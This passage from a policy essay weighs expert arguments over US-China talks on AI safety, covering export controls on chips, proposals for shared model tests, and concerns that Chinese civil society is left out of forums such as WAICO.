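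But these experts have views of their own. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official talks in January, four months before Beijing announced them. In May, experts also disagreed about who should lead. An essay from the think tank CICIR argued that only China and the United States could bring the world to an effective framework, while Cai warned against a closed club and wanted the Global South included. The experts' closeness to officials can even help, because Beijing could probably accept a proposal that Xiao is willing to publish. Kelly and colleagues add that if Americans stay away, the risk will remain and others will design the frameworks without them.

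McGuire makes the harder objection that Beijing uses safety talks to gain technology. McGuire says that in 2024 the United States sent leading technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. McGuire was in a position to know, but the contrast is somewhat overdrawn. According to Sheehan, the foreign ministry led a Chinese delegation that also included officials from MOST, MIIT, the NDRC and the CAC. These were the right agencies, but their officials may not have discussed safety.

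McGuire accepts dialogue but recommends limiting it strictly to safety and tightening export controls at the same time, so that Beijing stops believing it can catch up. McGuire expected Chinese firms to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026, and thought tighter controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then have more reason to accept limits that also applied to the United States.

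Graylin heard requests at WAIC that support McGuire's suspicion. Chinese contacts most often asked Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Some also argued that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. This argument has some merit because safety tests use computing power, but a company could also use any extra chips for a larger model.

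Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but still favours small agreements. Graylin judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check the other. A shared set of model tests could do that without trust, just as the two navies reached their 1972 agreement while expecting to remain adversaries. Graylin would also consider removing a few companies from the lists on a trial basis, which is the sort of exchange McGuire wants to exclude.

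Events since May have weakened the fear that talks must lead to concessions on chips, though they have not settled the argument. The United States tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence. But Beijing has not yet been asked to give up anything important in the talks. McGuire had also predicted that neither country would willingly give up the military advantages of AI outside nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would prove this wrong only if it restricts something either army wants to do.

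A third objection is that neither government represents Chinese people whose main worry is surveillance or censorship, and foreigners leave them out if they treat capacity-building and human control as "the Chinese view". Even a technical agreement could harm these critics. If the two sides never defined an "AI incident", for example, the CAC could count a chatbot that criticises the party as one. Supporters of engagement can answer that narrow talks about hackers and pathogens do not require anyone to endorse censorship. This is true as long as the agenda stays narrow and the definitions are public, but it still gives the critics no way to be heard.

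WAICO may make that problem worse. Basu observes that China-backed companies, academics and "government-organized nongovernmental organizations" are filling the space the United States has left. The Trump administration withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and American-funded groups that opposed Chinese positions at international bodies have less money. A foreign delegate who asks to meet Chinese civil society at such a forum may therefore be introduced to an organisation that the government set up.

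Basu does not expect developing countries to adopt Beijing's approach wholesale, since few did so in earlier disputes over internet governance. Many want both Chinese technology and human rights safeguards. Their governments could use WAICO's first rules to ask for a place for independent researchers and rights groups, which Chinese critics cannot demand for themselves.
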